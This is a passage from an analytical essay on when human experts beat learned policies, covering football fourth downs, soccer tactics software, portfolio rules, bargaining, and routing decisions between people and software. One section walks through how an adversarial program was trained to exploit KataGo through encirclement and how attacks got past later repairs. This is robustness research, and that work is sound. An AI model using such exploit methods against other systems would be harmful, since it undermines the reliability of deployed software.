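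Coaches may also have goals besides winning. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that they choose as if they judged each option by how it turns out when things go fairly badly. In BYU's *Risk it or kick it*, the researcher Nathan Sandholtz mentions reputation and how owners and fans see the coach. A coach who would be fired for a failed gamble but not for a routine punt may be sensible to punt, even when gambling would win more games.

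The 33rd Team, a football website, reports that teams needing 5 yards or fewer on fourth down now go for it about 35% of the time, up from 21% in 2017.

### Half as much data as it seems

Brill and colleagues trained their model on 229,635 first-down plays from only 4,101 games, or about 56 plays per game. They labeled each play by whether the team with the ball won the game, so a lucky bounce that decides a game in the last minute changes all 56 labels. In simulations, a model trained on such data was about as accurate as one trained on half as many plays with independent results.

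Half of 229,635 is still a large number, but the model has to spread it over countless combinations of score, time and field position, and the differences it is looking for are small. Suppose an analyst wanted to settle a single decision just by counting wins. The two options give winning chances close to 50%, and n teams try each. The standard error of the difference between their winning rates, which measures its typical chance variation, is

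√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

If the true difference is 2 percentage points, it equals two standard errors when

2 × √(0.5/n) = 0.02, so n = 5,000

The analyst therefore needs about 5,000 independent results for each option, or 10,000 games. At the number of games per season in this dataset, which covers 16 seasons, that would take 39 seasons even if every game included the decision. Even with 5,000 results for each option, the observed difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take four times as many games.

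A fourth-down model can work with less data because it doesn't estimate each decision separately. It uses third-down and fourth-down plays from all kinds of games to estimate the chance of gaining 3 yards, and each play has its own result. It also assumes that similar situations have similar values. This makes better use of the data but can introduce errors if the assumptions are wrong.

To see how much the recommendations depended on which games were in the dataset, Brill and colleagues built 101 alternative versions of it. They drew games at random, allowing repeats, then drew each team's possessions within those games the same way. They trained a complete model on each version and counted how many gave the original recommendation. For the Patriots, 56% of the models recommended going for it and 44% the field goal. The 90% confidence interval for the gain from going for it ran from −4 to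 5 percentage points.

Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, the results were:

| Agreement among the models | Label | Share of fourth downs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 83% | Confident | 48% |
| 67% to 83% | Lean | 25% |
| Below 67% | Uncertain | 27% |

These figures probably overstate how much we can conclude from the data, because resampling doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. Brill and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't criticise a coach for ignoring an uncertain recommendation, however large the estimated gain.

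But if the record leaves a model unsure which of two options is better, it doesn't favor the coach's choice either. Where the models agreed, coaches chose correctly on 91% of the plays that called for a kick but only 49% of those that called for going for it. So the study found the same caution in coaches that Romer had, even though it recommends humility to analysts.

### What a coach can see

Scientific American reports that coaches have questioned how well an economist's model captures real matchups. A coach may know that a key blocker is limping, that the opponent's best defender struggles against a particular play, or that the other team expects a kick. Public models also don't account for which play the team would run, even though the Philadelphia Eagles' "tush push", in which teammates shove the player with the ball forward, succeeds much more often than an average attempt to gain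 1 yard.

Romer tested whether information of this kind could explain the caution. If coaches went for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, those attempts should have gone much better than average. In 1,338 attempts, the results almost exactly matched what he predicted from ordinary third downs. Some of those teams may have been desperate, which would have worsened the results, but adjusting for the score and the strength of the teams made little difference.

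Coaches had the advantage of seeing exactly how far the team had to go, while the official record lists every distance under 2 yards as "fourth-and-1". Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, used tracking chips in the ball to recover the true distances. On plays listed as fourth-and-1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards and teams that kicked typically needed 0.98. The difference matters because teams that went for it succeeded about 79% of the time when they needed only inches and about 55% of the time at the long end of the category.

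In *What was lost?* (2019), Yam and Lopez matched similar plays and estimated that a bolder strategy would add 0.4 wins per team per year. Lopez repeated the analysis on newer seasons and got 0.35 with rounded distances but 0.22 with exact ones. So roughly 40% of the apparent benefit of boldness came from analysts lacking the exact distances, which coaches had. This fits the explanation that people have more information, which tracking data can now give a model.

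Other things coaches notice may mislead them. *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* finds that coaches respond more strongly to failed fourth downs earlier in a game than to successful ones, and that this leads to worse decisions. Romer had found no momentum after very good or very bad plays.

Coaches also get little practice with the option they avoid. In *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions*, Ruscio and Guiliano (2021) examined about 73,000 fourth downs from 2001 to 2019 and found that teams went for it on only 13% of them. Coaches who always kick can't learn what would have happened if they had gone for it. Brill and Wyner asked nine football fans how often teams succeed when they need 5 yards on fourth down. The average guess was 36%, well below the true rate. An NFL front-office worker also guessed too low, but this was not a survey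 of coaches.

Ruscio and Guiliano found that following two simple rules, based only on field position and the distance needed, was weakly associated with winning. Following a machine-learning model that also considered the score, the clock, the weather and the teams' relative strength was much more strongly associated with winning. Coaches may therefore have been right to ignore the simple rules in many cases. But the study is observational, and it doesn't isolate decisions in which a coach rejected good advice because of an injury or a matchup.

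No study appears to show that departures of that kind win more games. Counting wins would again take thousands of results, but one common claim is easier to test. Coaches could record, before the play, each attempt they expect to go unusually well. If these attempts succeed 10 percentage points more often than the model predicts, about 100 of them would be enough to show the difference at two standard errors. Meehl wanted this kind of count from experts who say a case is different.

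### Corner kicks at Liverpool

In soccer, a team wins a corner kick when an opponent is the last to touch the ball before it crosses the opponent's own goal line. An attacker kicks the ball from the corner of the field, usually towards a crowd of players in front of the goal. A match has about ten corners. Play stops before each one, so both teams can take up practised positions, which makes corners one of the few moments a coach can largely plan.

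In *TacticAI*, Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023) trained software to predict what happens at a corner and suggest better player positions. Liverpool FC supplied records of 9,693 Premier League corners, of which 7,176 were complete enough to use. About a quarter led to a shot. The software receives each player's team, height and weight, and their position and velocity at the moment of the kick.

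To get more out of so few examples, the researchers used the symmetry of the field. A corner from the left is much like a mirror image of one from the right, and swapping the two ends of the field changes nothing important either. The software processes all four reflected versions of each corner together and is built to treat them alike, which is guaranteed by its design. The reflections add no new results to the 7,176 corners, but the software doesn't have to use any of those corners to learn that left and right are equivalent. This measurably improved its predictions.

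For 78% of the corners it had not seen in training, the player who touched the ball first was among its top three guesses. Predicting shots was harder until the researchers split the problem in two:

P(shot) = Σ_i P(shot | player i touches the ball first) × P(player i touches the ball first)

This raised the F1 score, the same combined measure used for the poaching models, from 0.52 to 0.64.

The software suggests new positions for one team's players to make a shot more or less likely. Five Liverpool staff (three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant) judged 50 of these suggestions, and a majority favoured the software's version in 45 cases (90%). This is good evidence that software can give experts useful suggestions about a multi-agent task without a huge archive.

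The raters saw each suggestion alongside the real corner and judged whether it was an improvement, so they presumably knew which was real. In a separate task without labels, they often could not tell real corners from altered ones. Liverpool was also a partner in the research.

It is also unclear whether the software beat the coaches or the players, because the players' real positions may not be the ones their coach had planned. Wang and colleagues say that the suggestions can help detect players who aren't responding to a tactic properly, and a coach watching a recording might make many of the same corrections.

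Most importantly, the evaluation relied on raters' opinions and did not count goals. According to the software's own shot predictor, its changes to the defence cut the chance of a shot from 75% to 69%, and its changes to the attack raised it from 18% to 31%. But these calculations kept the other team's positions fixed. Real defenders would follow an attacker who moved, so the actual gain could be smaller. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), a review of basketball research, warns against treating accurate predictions as evidence that a recommendation improved the decision.

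A trial in real matches could count shots, which are much more common than goals. If new positions raised the share of corners with a shot from 24% to 29%, the trial would need about 620 corners with each set of positions, old and new, for the difference to reach two standard errors. A club that takes five corners in each of 38 league matches would need more than six seasons to do this, while twenty such clubs together could do it in one.

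### Open play and all 22 players

Once play resumes, everyone is moving and possible sequences of moves multiply quickly. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TacEleven*, trained a program on about 1.08 million recorded actions, such as passes and runs with the ball. It generates several ways in which play could continue, and a second model picks the one that best fits a tactical instruction. Players, coaches and three experts from the French club AJ Auxerre compared its suggestions with what the real teams had done, knowing which was which:

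| Who rated the suggestions | Length of suggestion | Better than the real play | Worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 participants | One action | 44% | 27% | 28% |
| Three Auxerre experts | One action | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Three Auxerre experts | Several actions | 41% | 31% | 28% |

The experts rated the software lower than the group as a whole did. For single actions, they preferred the professionals' choice more often than the software's, a very different result from the 90% at Liverpool. The raters, questions and situations all differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to open play being harder. With three experts, one person's taste also has a large effect. Zhao and colleagues argue that even a 34% success rate is useful because the software can produce many ideas easily, which is reasonable if a coach has time to sort through them.

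Other researchers are trying to value every player's actions, including those of the 21 without the ball. In *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2025) built a model for this and chose its inputs with feedback from the coach of a Japanese team. Besides raw positions, the inputs include quantities that matter to a coach, such as how soon an opponent could reach a player or block a pass. The model also excludes shooting as an option for players without the ball. These changes improved its predictions of players' actions.

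Even with those inputs, a model that valued each player's actions independently gave oversimplified advice. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) found that the model rated running forward as the best choice for players without the ball in 99.21% of situations. If everyone runs forward, the player with the ball has no safe pass, and nobody is left to defend if the team loses it.

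Ide and colleagues' new model treats each spell of possession as a game among all 22 players. It learned from 50 matches in Japan's top league, with 45 more used for validation and testing. The action it recommended most often was its top choice in only 17.63% of situations. They caution that varied advice isn't necessarily good, and that the two models differ in several other ways. The new model also learns values from what players did next, without calculating how opponents would respond to a better choice.

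As a rough check, they compared each team's average value in the test matches with its expected goals for the season, a measure of how many good chances it created. The correlation was −0.37 for the older model and 0.29 for the new one. With only 20 teams, a correlation of 0.29 could easily arise by chance.

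## Why people did better, and where the explanation fails

Football is typical of the six cases in one respect. Researchers rarely put experts and a learned policy in the same situations and scored both on results. The main comparisons were:

| Task | What researchers compared | Measure | Data behind the software | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | A person with a program, and two people | Points for soup | About eight human games per kitchen | Crowdworkers | The program trained with human data beat human pairs in two of five kitchens |
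| Hanabi | Programs and experts, each with many human partners | Score out of 25 | Recorded human games | Experts with over 500 hours of play | Programs ahead overall, experts ahead with other experts |
| Diplomacy, DORA | One program and six people | Rank | No human games | Beginners to experts | 28 of 39 regular players ranked above it |
| Diplomacy, Diplodocus-High | One program and six people | Rank | A large archive of human games | Beginners to experts | Ranked above all 39 |
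| Air traffic control | Two programs and a training standard | Instructors' grades | About 30 practice exercises | None took the exam alongside | Both programs failed on safety |
| Driverless cars | Waymo's cars and human drivers | Injury crashes per mile | Not public | Average drivers | 82% fewer crashes, but no human rate for entering closed lanes |
| Wildlife patrols | Areas of high and low predicted risk | Signs of poaching | 155 positive examples in six years at Srepok | Rangers, who did the searching | The model picked out risky areas, but nobody tested the rangers' own choices |
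| Fourth downs | Coaches' choices and a model's | Estimated chance of winning | 4,101 games | Professional coaches | Coaches were too cautious |
| Corner kicks | Real and suggested positions | Staff opinion | 7,176 corners | Five Liverpool staff | Most raters preferred the suggestion in 45 of 50 cases |

Experienced people clearly beat a learned policy in only one of these comparisons, the Diplomacy tournament with DORA. The Hanabi experts' lead with expert partners was only a trend. In most of the other cases, the software did better or was never tested against the experts' own decisions. So there is no general human advantage to explain, but software has several specific weaknesses, each of which may let people do better.

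### Five explanations

Shared conventions are the best-supported explanation, because experimenters changed how a program trained while keeping the task the same. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting values played badly among each other's copies. In Hanabi, training a program alongside an imitator of human players worked better when the imitator had learned from more human games. Conventions may also partly explain Falcon's low marks for controlling, since pilots and colleagues expect standard manoeuvres. They explain little about poaching, where one side gains by being unpredictable.

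Sometimes people were pursuing an aim that the software's objective left out. The cook wanted tomato soup but had a partner trained to make onion soup. The air traffic examiners wanted aircraft to stay apart even if a descent went slower than forecast. A coach who punts to avoid being fired also has an aim that the model leaves out, but that aim only explains the choice and doesn't make it win more games.

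The software may also lack information. In football, part of the apparent gain from bolder play disappeared once Lopez added the exact distances that coaches could see. Rangers knew which rivers were impassable in the wet season. In both cases, researchers could add the missing facts once they knew about them.

The natural explanation for Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and police roadblocks is that these situations make up a tiny share of its driving. But the evidence that human drivers do better is weak, because nobody knows how often people make the same mistakes.

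Finally, small samples make value estimates noisy. More than a quarter of fourth-down recommendations were too uncertain to rely on. Noise explains why software might be wrong, but not why a person would be right, and a person usually has a smaller sample. After 20 seasons of 17 games each, a coach has seen 340 games, compared with the model's 4,101.

These explanations leave out situated cognition because none of the cases shows how much it contributes. People did repair misunderstandings as they went. Overcooked players moved out of the way of a program that didn't yield, and a highway patrol officer swerved in front of a car that hadn't stopped for a roadblock. But no experiment compared people who could make such repairs with people who had the same knowledge but couldn't make them.

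### Three agents, six agents and 500 records

Small samples are a particular problem in multi-agent tasks because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. A planner choosing for three agents, each with five possible actions, has 5³ = 125 joint actions to compare. With six agents there are 5⁶ = 15,625.

Suppose each agent has five possible actions, and an archive contains 500 records of one situation, spread as evenly as possible across the joint actions. With three agents, there are 4 records per joint action. With six, the average is about 0.03, and at least 15,125 of the 15,625 joint actions have no record. Controlling only one of the six agents doesn't remove the problem, because the value of its action still depends on what the other five do.

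Software can get round this, for example by assuming that the value of a joint action is the sum of what each pair of agents contributes. Six agents form 15 pairs with 25 combinations each, which leaves 375 numbers to estimate. Every record provides information about all 15 pairs, and each combination appears in about 20 of the 500 records. The assumption fails when the value depends on three agents together, as when two defenders follow one attacker and leave another free.

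Without such structure, choosing the action with the highest estimate can be worse than following a habit. Suppose the 125 joint actions are worth 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between them. Luck matters much more, so the result of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 10. A simple rule, perhaps something experienced players have always done, picks an action worth 11. An optimiser averages the n records of each action and picks the highest average. If values and luck both follow a bell curve, the action it picks is really worth, on average,

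10 + 2.59 / √(1 + 100/n)

where 2.59 is how many standard deviations the highest of 125 random draws typically lies above the mean. The optimiser's own estimate of that action averages 10 + 2.59 × √(1 + 100/n). This gives:

| Records per joint action | Records in total | What the optimiser expects | What it gets | What the simple rule gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 23.2 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 18 | 2,250 | 16.6 | 11.0 | 11 |
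| 100 | 12,500 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 11 |
| No limit | No limit | 12.6 | 12.6 | 11 |

With 500 records, the optimiser mostly picks an action whose recorded results were good by luck. Its predicted reward is more than twice the reward it actually gets, and the simple rule does better. The optimiser overtakes the rule at about 2,250 records. With six agents and a rule of the same quality, that would take more than 100,000 records.

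### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

The best-known real example comes from finance. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 optimising methods with the rule of splitting money equally among the available assets. They used past returns to choose each optimised portfolio, then measured how it performed afterwards. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 methods consistently earned a higher return for the risk taken than equal shares did.

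An optimiser for 25 assets has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which describe how each pair of assets moves together. Splitting the money equally requires no estimates, so it can't put extra money into an asset that did well by luck. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

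As data grows, a learned model overtakes a simple rule sooner if the rule ignores something important. In football, a machine-learning model trained on tens of thousands of fourth downs did much better than two simple rules that ignored the score and the clock. For poaching, where there were far fewer positive examples, simple decision trees predicted better than CAPTURE, a more complex model.

This argument favors experts only if their habits are good simple rules and they don't make too many exceptions. A rule like equal shares can be applied without an expert investor, and Meehl's successors found that simple formulas usually match or beat experienced people too.

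### A hole in a superhuman Go program

Lack of practice can't fully explain human wins in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture an opponent's group by surrounding it so that it touches no empty point. KataGo, a freely available program, learned Go by self-play and plays far above human level.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program only to beat KataGo. It worked like this:

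1. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, so KataGo couldn't adapt.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict the replies.
3. It learned only from its own moves, starting with weak early versions of KataGo and moving on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early. The researchers blocked that method and trained another attacker, which learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

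The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million per move. But the attacker lost to human amateurs because it was bad at ordinary Go.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. A forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, mentions a report that a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur, also succeeded.

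KataGo had trained on a very large number of games, but probably very few in which one side encircled a large ring of stones, because nothing in its training against copies of itself led to that kind of play. This supports the explanation based on rare situations. It also shows that the total amount of training data can be a poor guide to how much a program has learned about a particular position.

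However, a program, not a person, discovered the strategy that exploits this weakness, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

People understood the attacking program's strategy well enough to use it against new opponents. The program itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, which it had not trained against. The human expert beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and other people used it against several more programs.

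### Repairs to KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. In each case they trained new attackers against the repaired program. These are results with the program searching 65,536 positions per move:

| Repair | How it worked | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | KataGo's developer started a fraction of a percent of its self-play games from encircling positions | 56% |
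| Repeated attack and defence | Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against an attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo | 42% |
| A different network | The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently | 78% |

The first two repairs worked against the attacks they were designed for. After practising with encircling positions, one version of KataGo won all 50 games against the original attacker. The new attackers mostly used variations on encirclement, such as a larger ring or a smaller group inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice these differences and find every variation about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular examples of encirclement but not the general idea, which people had grasped.

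The new network's failure suggests that the original type of network was not to blame. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round repair in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Another attacker, trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

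The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024. No later test of the encircling strategy appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the strategy still works against versions from late 2026.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a different kind of victory, beating KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Lantz, in *go lives*, describes the head start as a slight advantage, roughly one extra move. A report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values it at about 17 points. By that estimate, KataGo made up more than 12 points in the second game, which Shin won by 4.5.

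According to the same report, KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time for the final moves. Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Shin played ordinary Go well enough to protect a lead, which doesn't show that Shin would win an even game.

### Students against language models in a delivery market

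Language models are trained on a lot of writing about strategy, so a lack of general knowledge probably isn't why they lose. Danassis (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, tested whether the models could write programs that compete in a market. In each match, two delivery companies, each with two vans, bid for 50 parcels one at a time. The company that asked for less money won the parcel and had to deliver it. The company with the higher final profit won the match.

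The cost of delivering a parcel depends on what else is in the van. Suppose each of two parcels costs 100 to deliver alone, but both together cost 120. A company can bid 80 for the first, which looks like a loss of 20. The second then costs only 20 more to deliver, so the company can bid 70, undercut a rival whose cost is 100, and make a total profit of 30. A good program therefore has to plan routes, guess which parcels will come up later, and predict the rival's bids.

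Twelve of the 57 programs came from students on a postgraduate course in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Language models wrote 40, and members of a university laboratory wrote five simple ones for comparison. Over 38,304 matches:

- Students' programs took the top five places, and the best won 97% of its matches.
- The best program by a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, came sixth with 85%.
- One of the simple programs estimated an average delivery cost and bid that for every parcel. It ranked above 33 of the 40 programs by language models, and above 4 of the 12 by students.

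Danassis also gave the winning student's code to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the program. The new version came tenth.

The contest favoured the students because Danassis chose 12 programs that had already done well in the course, while each language model had two attempts with each of five kinds of prompt. But it favoured the models in other ways, because the researchers had them fix any bugs found, left the students' programs unchanged and counted a crash as a loss.

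Some students, given two or three weeks, designed better strategies than the models did. However, no person bid in the market, and many of the students' programs probably estimated costs and values too, so the result doesn't compare human judgement with value-driven algorithms.

The models are also more than a year old. The best of their programs already ranked above 7 of the 12 student programs, so a rerun with models from late 2026 could easily put a language model first. No such rerun appears to be public. Danassis mentions that a custom OpenAI system came second against human programmers in a July 2025 contest to direct a fleet of robots, but the programs in that contest did not compete directly with one another.

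### Fair trades and profitable ones

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found no human advantage in bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, and the researchers paid them according to their gains.

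The researchers then repeated the games with groups of language models and groups of "Bayesian" programs. A Bayesian program starts with every possible set of values for the other players and rules out those that conflict with the trades those players accept or refuse. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which makes it a value-driven algorithm. It needed no training data because the rules of the game specified how the values were drawn.

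The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the most that players could have gained if a planner had known everyone's values:

| Players | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74% to 80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54% to 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% to 45% |

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often gave away more than it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often refused these trades, but the ones that went through were valuable.

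Each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian programs had the same advantage as a cook trained through self-play that shares a kitchen with a copy of itself. Each program treated the other players as if they would accept any trade that left them better off, which was true when those players were copies of the program.

People might refuse profitable trades that seem unfair. Suppose a Bayesian program offers a person 3 green chips for 5 red ones. To that person, a green chip is worth 50 cents and a red chip 20 cents, so they would gain 50 cents from the trade, but they refuse because five for three seems unfair. The program concludes that a red chip must be worth at least 30 cents to them. This rules out the true value, and the program's method can't reconsider it. The study doesn't show how often this would happen or what it would cost.

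The language models in the main comparison date from 2024, and there appears to be no public rerun with models from late 2026. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) comes closer to testing mixed groups. Its agent plays bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against a changing population of people and programs. It chooses actions using estimates of how that population is currently responding, because standard theories don't specify how such a mixture reacts to repeated pressure.

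### Would more data end the human advantage?

An engineer could argue that each human advantage reflects only the policy's stage of development and will disappear once someone records what people do. Diplomacy fits this argument very well, since only a year separated DORA from Diplodocus. The simulated driving policies needed just half an hour of human data, and Hawk's developers improved it using only interviews and written criticism.

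Defenders of this argument can attribute any remaining human advantage to a lack of recorded data. To make it testable, they would have to specify how much data learned policies would need to match people, or by what date they would do so. Halving the random error in estimates from Srepok's six years of poaching records would require four times as many records. Collecting them would take another 18 years at the same rate, and poachers would have changed their habits by then.

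More records should remove an advantage based on conventions fairly quickly, provided the conventions stay the same, but the software itself may change them. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might bargain more aggressively once they realise they are dealing with a language model that gives in easily. Records of how people bargained with one another would then be out of date.

A program must also use the records to predict what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games. Its title suggests that training models to behave well makes them better at describing how people should play than how they actually play.

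A policy can practice any amount without learning an aim that its objective leaves out. For example, a policy controlling a cook could make onion soup a million more times without learning that its partner wants tomato. Records of people's own choices could reveal the aim, but someone would still have to change the reward.

More records of the same kind don't supply missing information either. A million more plays listed as "fourth-and-1" would not reveal that the true distance was 0.7 yards, but a chip in the ball does. People may keep the advantage they get from private conversations for longer, since an informant's tip about tonight's snares is useless by the time it could become training data.

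Noisy estimates improve slowly with more data, but they don't give people a lasting advantage, because people also have to learn from noisy results.

Rare situations are harder to judge. An event that one driver meets once in 500 hours would happen about 60 times a day in a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Recording such events should therefore be easy. But recordings alone may not be enough, since Waymo's cars entered more closed lanes after an update meant to prevent this.

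An opponent who invents new situations is a bigger problem, because no recordings of those situations exist yet. After KataGo had trained for nine rounds against earlier forms of encirclement, its attackers still kept finding new ones. People who understood one form could defend against all of them.

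## Dividing decisions between people and software

The people who can spot an encirclement in Go are still no match for KataGo at ordinary play. When strengths differ this much, neither side has to make every decision. An organisation can bring in people's knowledge at four points:

| When people act | What knowledge this captures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, by setting aims and rules | What they can put into words in advance | Hours or weeks of interviews, and more for each revision |
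| During training, by correcting the software | Faults they recognise when they see them | A few sessions of watching and commenting |
| During use, when the software defers to them | Judgement about one case, including facts nobody recorded | Time for each deferred case, and enough staff for the busiest hour |
| During use, by overriding the software | The same, for cases the software did not pass on | Attention to every decision |

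### Rules written in advance

Rules need no human attention once the software is running. They work well for knowledge that experts can state, such as an agreed exit level for each aircraft, and for limits that should hold whatever the software calculates.

Without such limits, automated pricing can go badly wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a textbook that reached a price of $23 million because programs set prices by tracking competitors. Suppose one seller's program always charges 1.25 times its competitor's price, and the competitor's program always charges 0.99 times the first seller's. Each rule looks sensible by itself, but each round of updates multiplies both prices by about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds. A maximum price or a person checking the page would have stopped the increase.

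But somebody has to think of the maximum price beforehand. Experts' rules can also be wrong, as when the general rules from the reserve in China made poaching predictions worse.

### Five comments in 25,000 games

It is often easier to notice a fault than to foresee it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, let a person comment at most five times while three programs learned to make salads together in a version of Overcooked. The method works like this:

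1. The programs practise for about 5,000 games by reinforcement learning.
2. Training pauses, and a person watches videos of them playing and comments in ordinary language.
3. A language model works out which cook each comment is for and turns it into an extra reward. For example, a comment that the red chef should get the onion becomes a penalty that grows with the red chef's distance from the onion.
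4. The programs train again with the extra reward, while the weights on older comments shrink.
5. If the team's score on the original task improves, the newest comment gets more weight. If not, it gets less.

In a kitchen divided by a counter, with a three-ingredient salad, the average returns were:

| How the programs used human comments | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments at the start only | 43.1 |
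| Repeated comments, turned directly into rewards | 45.3 |
| Repeated comments, sorted by cook | 68.7 |
| Repeated comments, sorted by cook and reweighted by results | 102.7 |

Comments at the start could not address faults that had not appeared yet, and rewards that the researchers wrote before training had a similar weakness. One set of rewards, given to cooks for picking up or chopping any ingredient, helped a lot. But fixed rewards could also leave several cooks crowding round the same object, whereas a person watching the video can tell one of them to do something else.

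Bad comments did little harm. When the researchers entered the comment "nothing to improve" after a badly coordinated game, the team performed only slightly worse than programs that had trained without comments. This is because, in the fifth step, a comment that does not help soon loses its weight.

These results come from three training runs in a simulated kitchen, and no person cooked alongside the programs. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drones to defend an area and found that both too much and too little human advice hurt. They also warn that expert labour is expensive and that people's feedback varies with mood and motivation.

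### Which cases to pass on

Some knowledge, such as a tip about tonight's snares, becomes available only when the case arrives. To use it, the software has to pass the right cases to people. A program that decides who handles each case is called a router.

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are routine and 100 unusual. The software gets 98% of the routine ones right and 60% of the unusual ones. People get 95% and 85%. The imperfect router in the table sends people 70% of the unusual cases and, by mistake, 10% of the routine ones.

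| Arrangement | Routine, right | Unusual, right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| People alone | 855 | 85 | 940 |
| Perfect router | 882 | 85 | 967 |
| Imperfect router | 879 | 78 | 957 |
| Imperfect router, and people get only 70% of their unusual cases right | 879 | 67 | 946 |

People and software are almost equally accurate overall, yet dividing the work well prevents up to 25 of the software's 58 errors. Referring an unusual case to a person gains 0.25 correct decisions on average, while referring a routine one loses 0.03. The router can therefore make about eight unnecessary referrals for each unusual case it catches without lowering overall accuracy, provided people have time for them. At five minutes a case, the router's 160 referrals take about 13 hours, compared with 83 hours if people decide every case.

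But the router has to be better than chance. If it picked 160 cases at random, it would send people about 16 unusual cases and 144 routine ones, and the total would be slightly below the software's 942.

The last row of the table matters because people may be less accurate on the cases a router sends them than on a mixed workload. Those cases may be harder than average and may come without the background that someone following the whole situation would have. They may also arrive all at once, as they did for Waymo's remote helpers during the blackout. If people's accuracy on these unusual cases fell below about 64%, the organisation would do better with the software alone.

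### Training a policy and a router together

In the example, someone already knew how accurate people and software were on each type of case. Usually an organisation has only a record of what people did and how it turned out. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, train a policy and a router from such a record.

For each past case i, the record gives the known facts x_i, the action a_i that a person took and the reward r_i that followed. It doesn't show what another action would have earned. The algorithm deals with this as follows:

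1. Estimate π₀(a|x), the probability that people choose action a in a case like x.
2. Set up two neural networks, a policy π(a|x) that chooses actions and a router d(x) that gives the probability of sending the case to a person.
3. Adjust both networks together to make this sum as large as possible, where C is the cost of a person's time:

Σ_i [ d(x_i)·(r_i − C) + (1 − d(x_i))·(π(a_i|x_i)/π₀(a_i|x_i))·r_i ]

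4. For a new case, ask a person if d(x) is above 0.5. Otherwise take the policy's most probable action.

The fraction π/π₀ corrects for the fact that people, not the policy, chose the recorded actions. Suppose loan officers offered a low interest rate to 25% of customers of a certain kind, and the policy would offer it to 75%. Each recorded low-rate offer then counts three times in the estimate of what the policy would earn.

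Training the policy and the router together lets the policy neglect the cases that people will handle and specialise in the rest. This is more complicated than training the best possible policy first and adding a router afterwards, but a small network can't be good at everything, and a policy trained alone uses some of its capacity on cases it won't be given.

The method depends on three assumptions:

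- No unrecorded information affected both the person's choice and the result.
- People sometimes tried every action in every kind of case.
- The recorded reward is what the action really earns in such a case.

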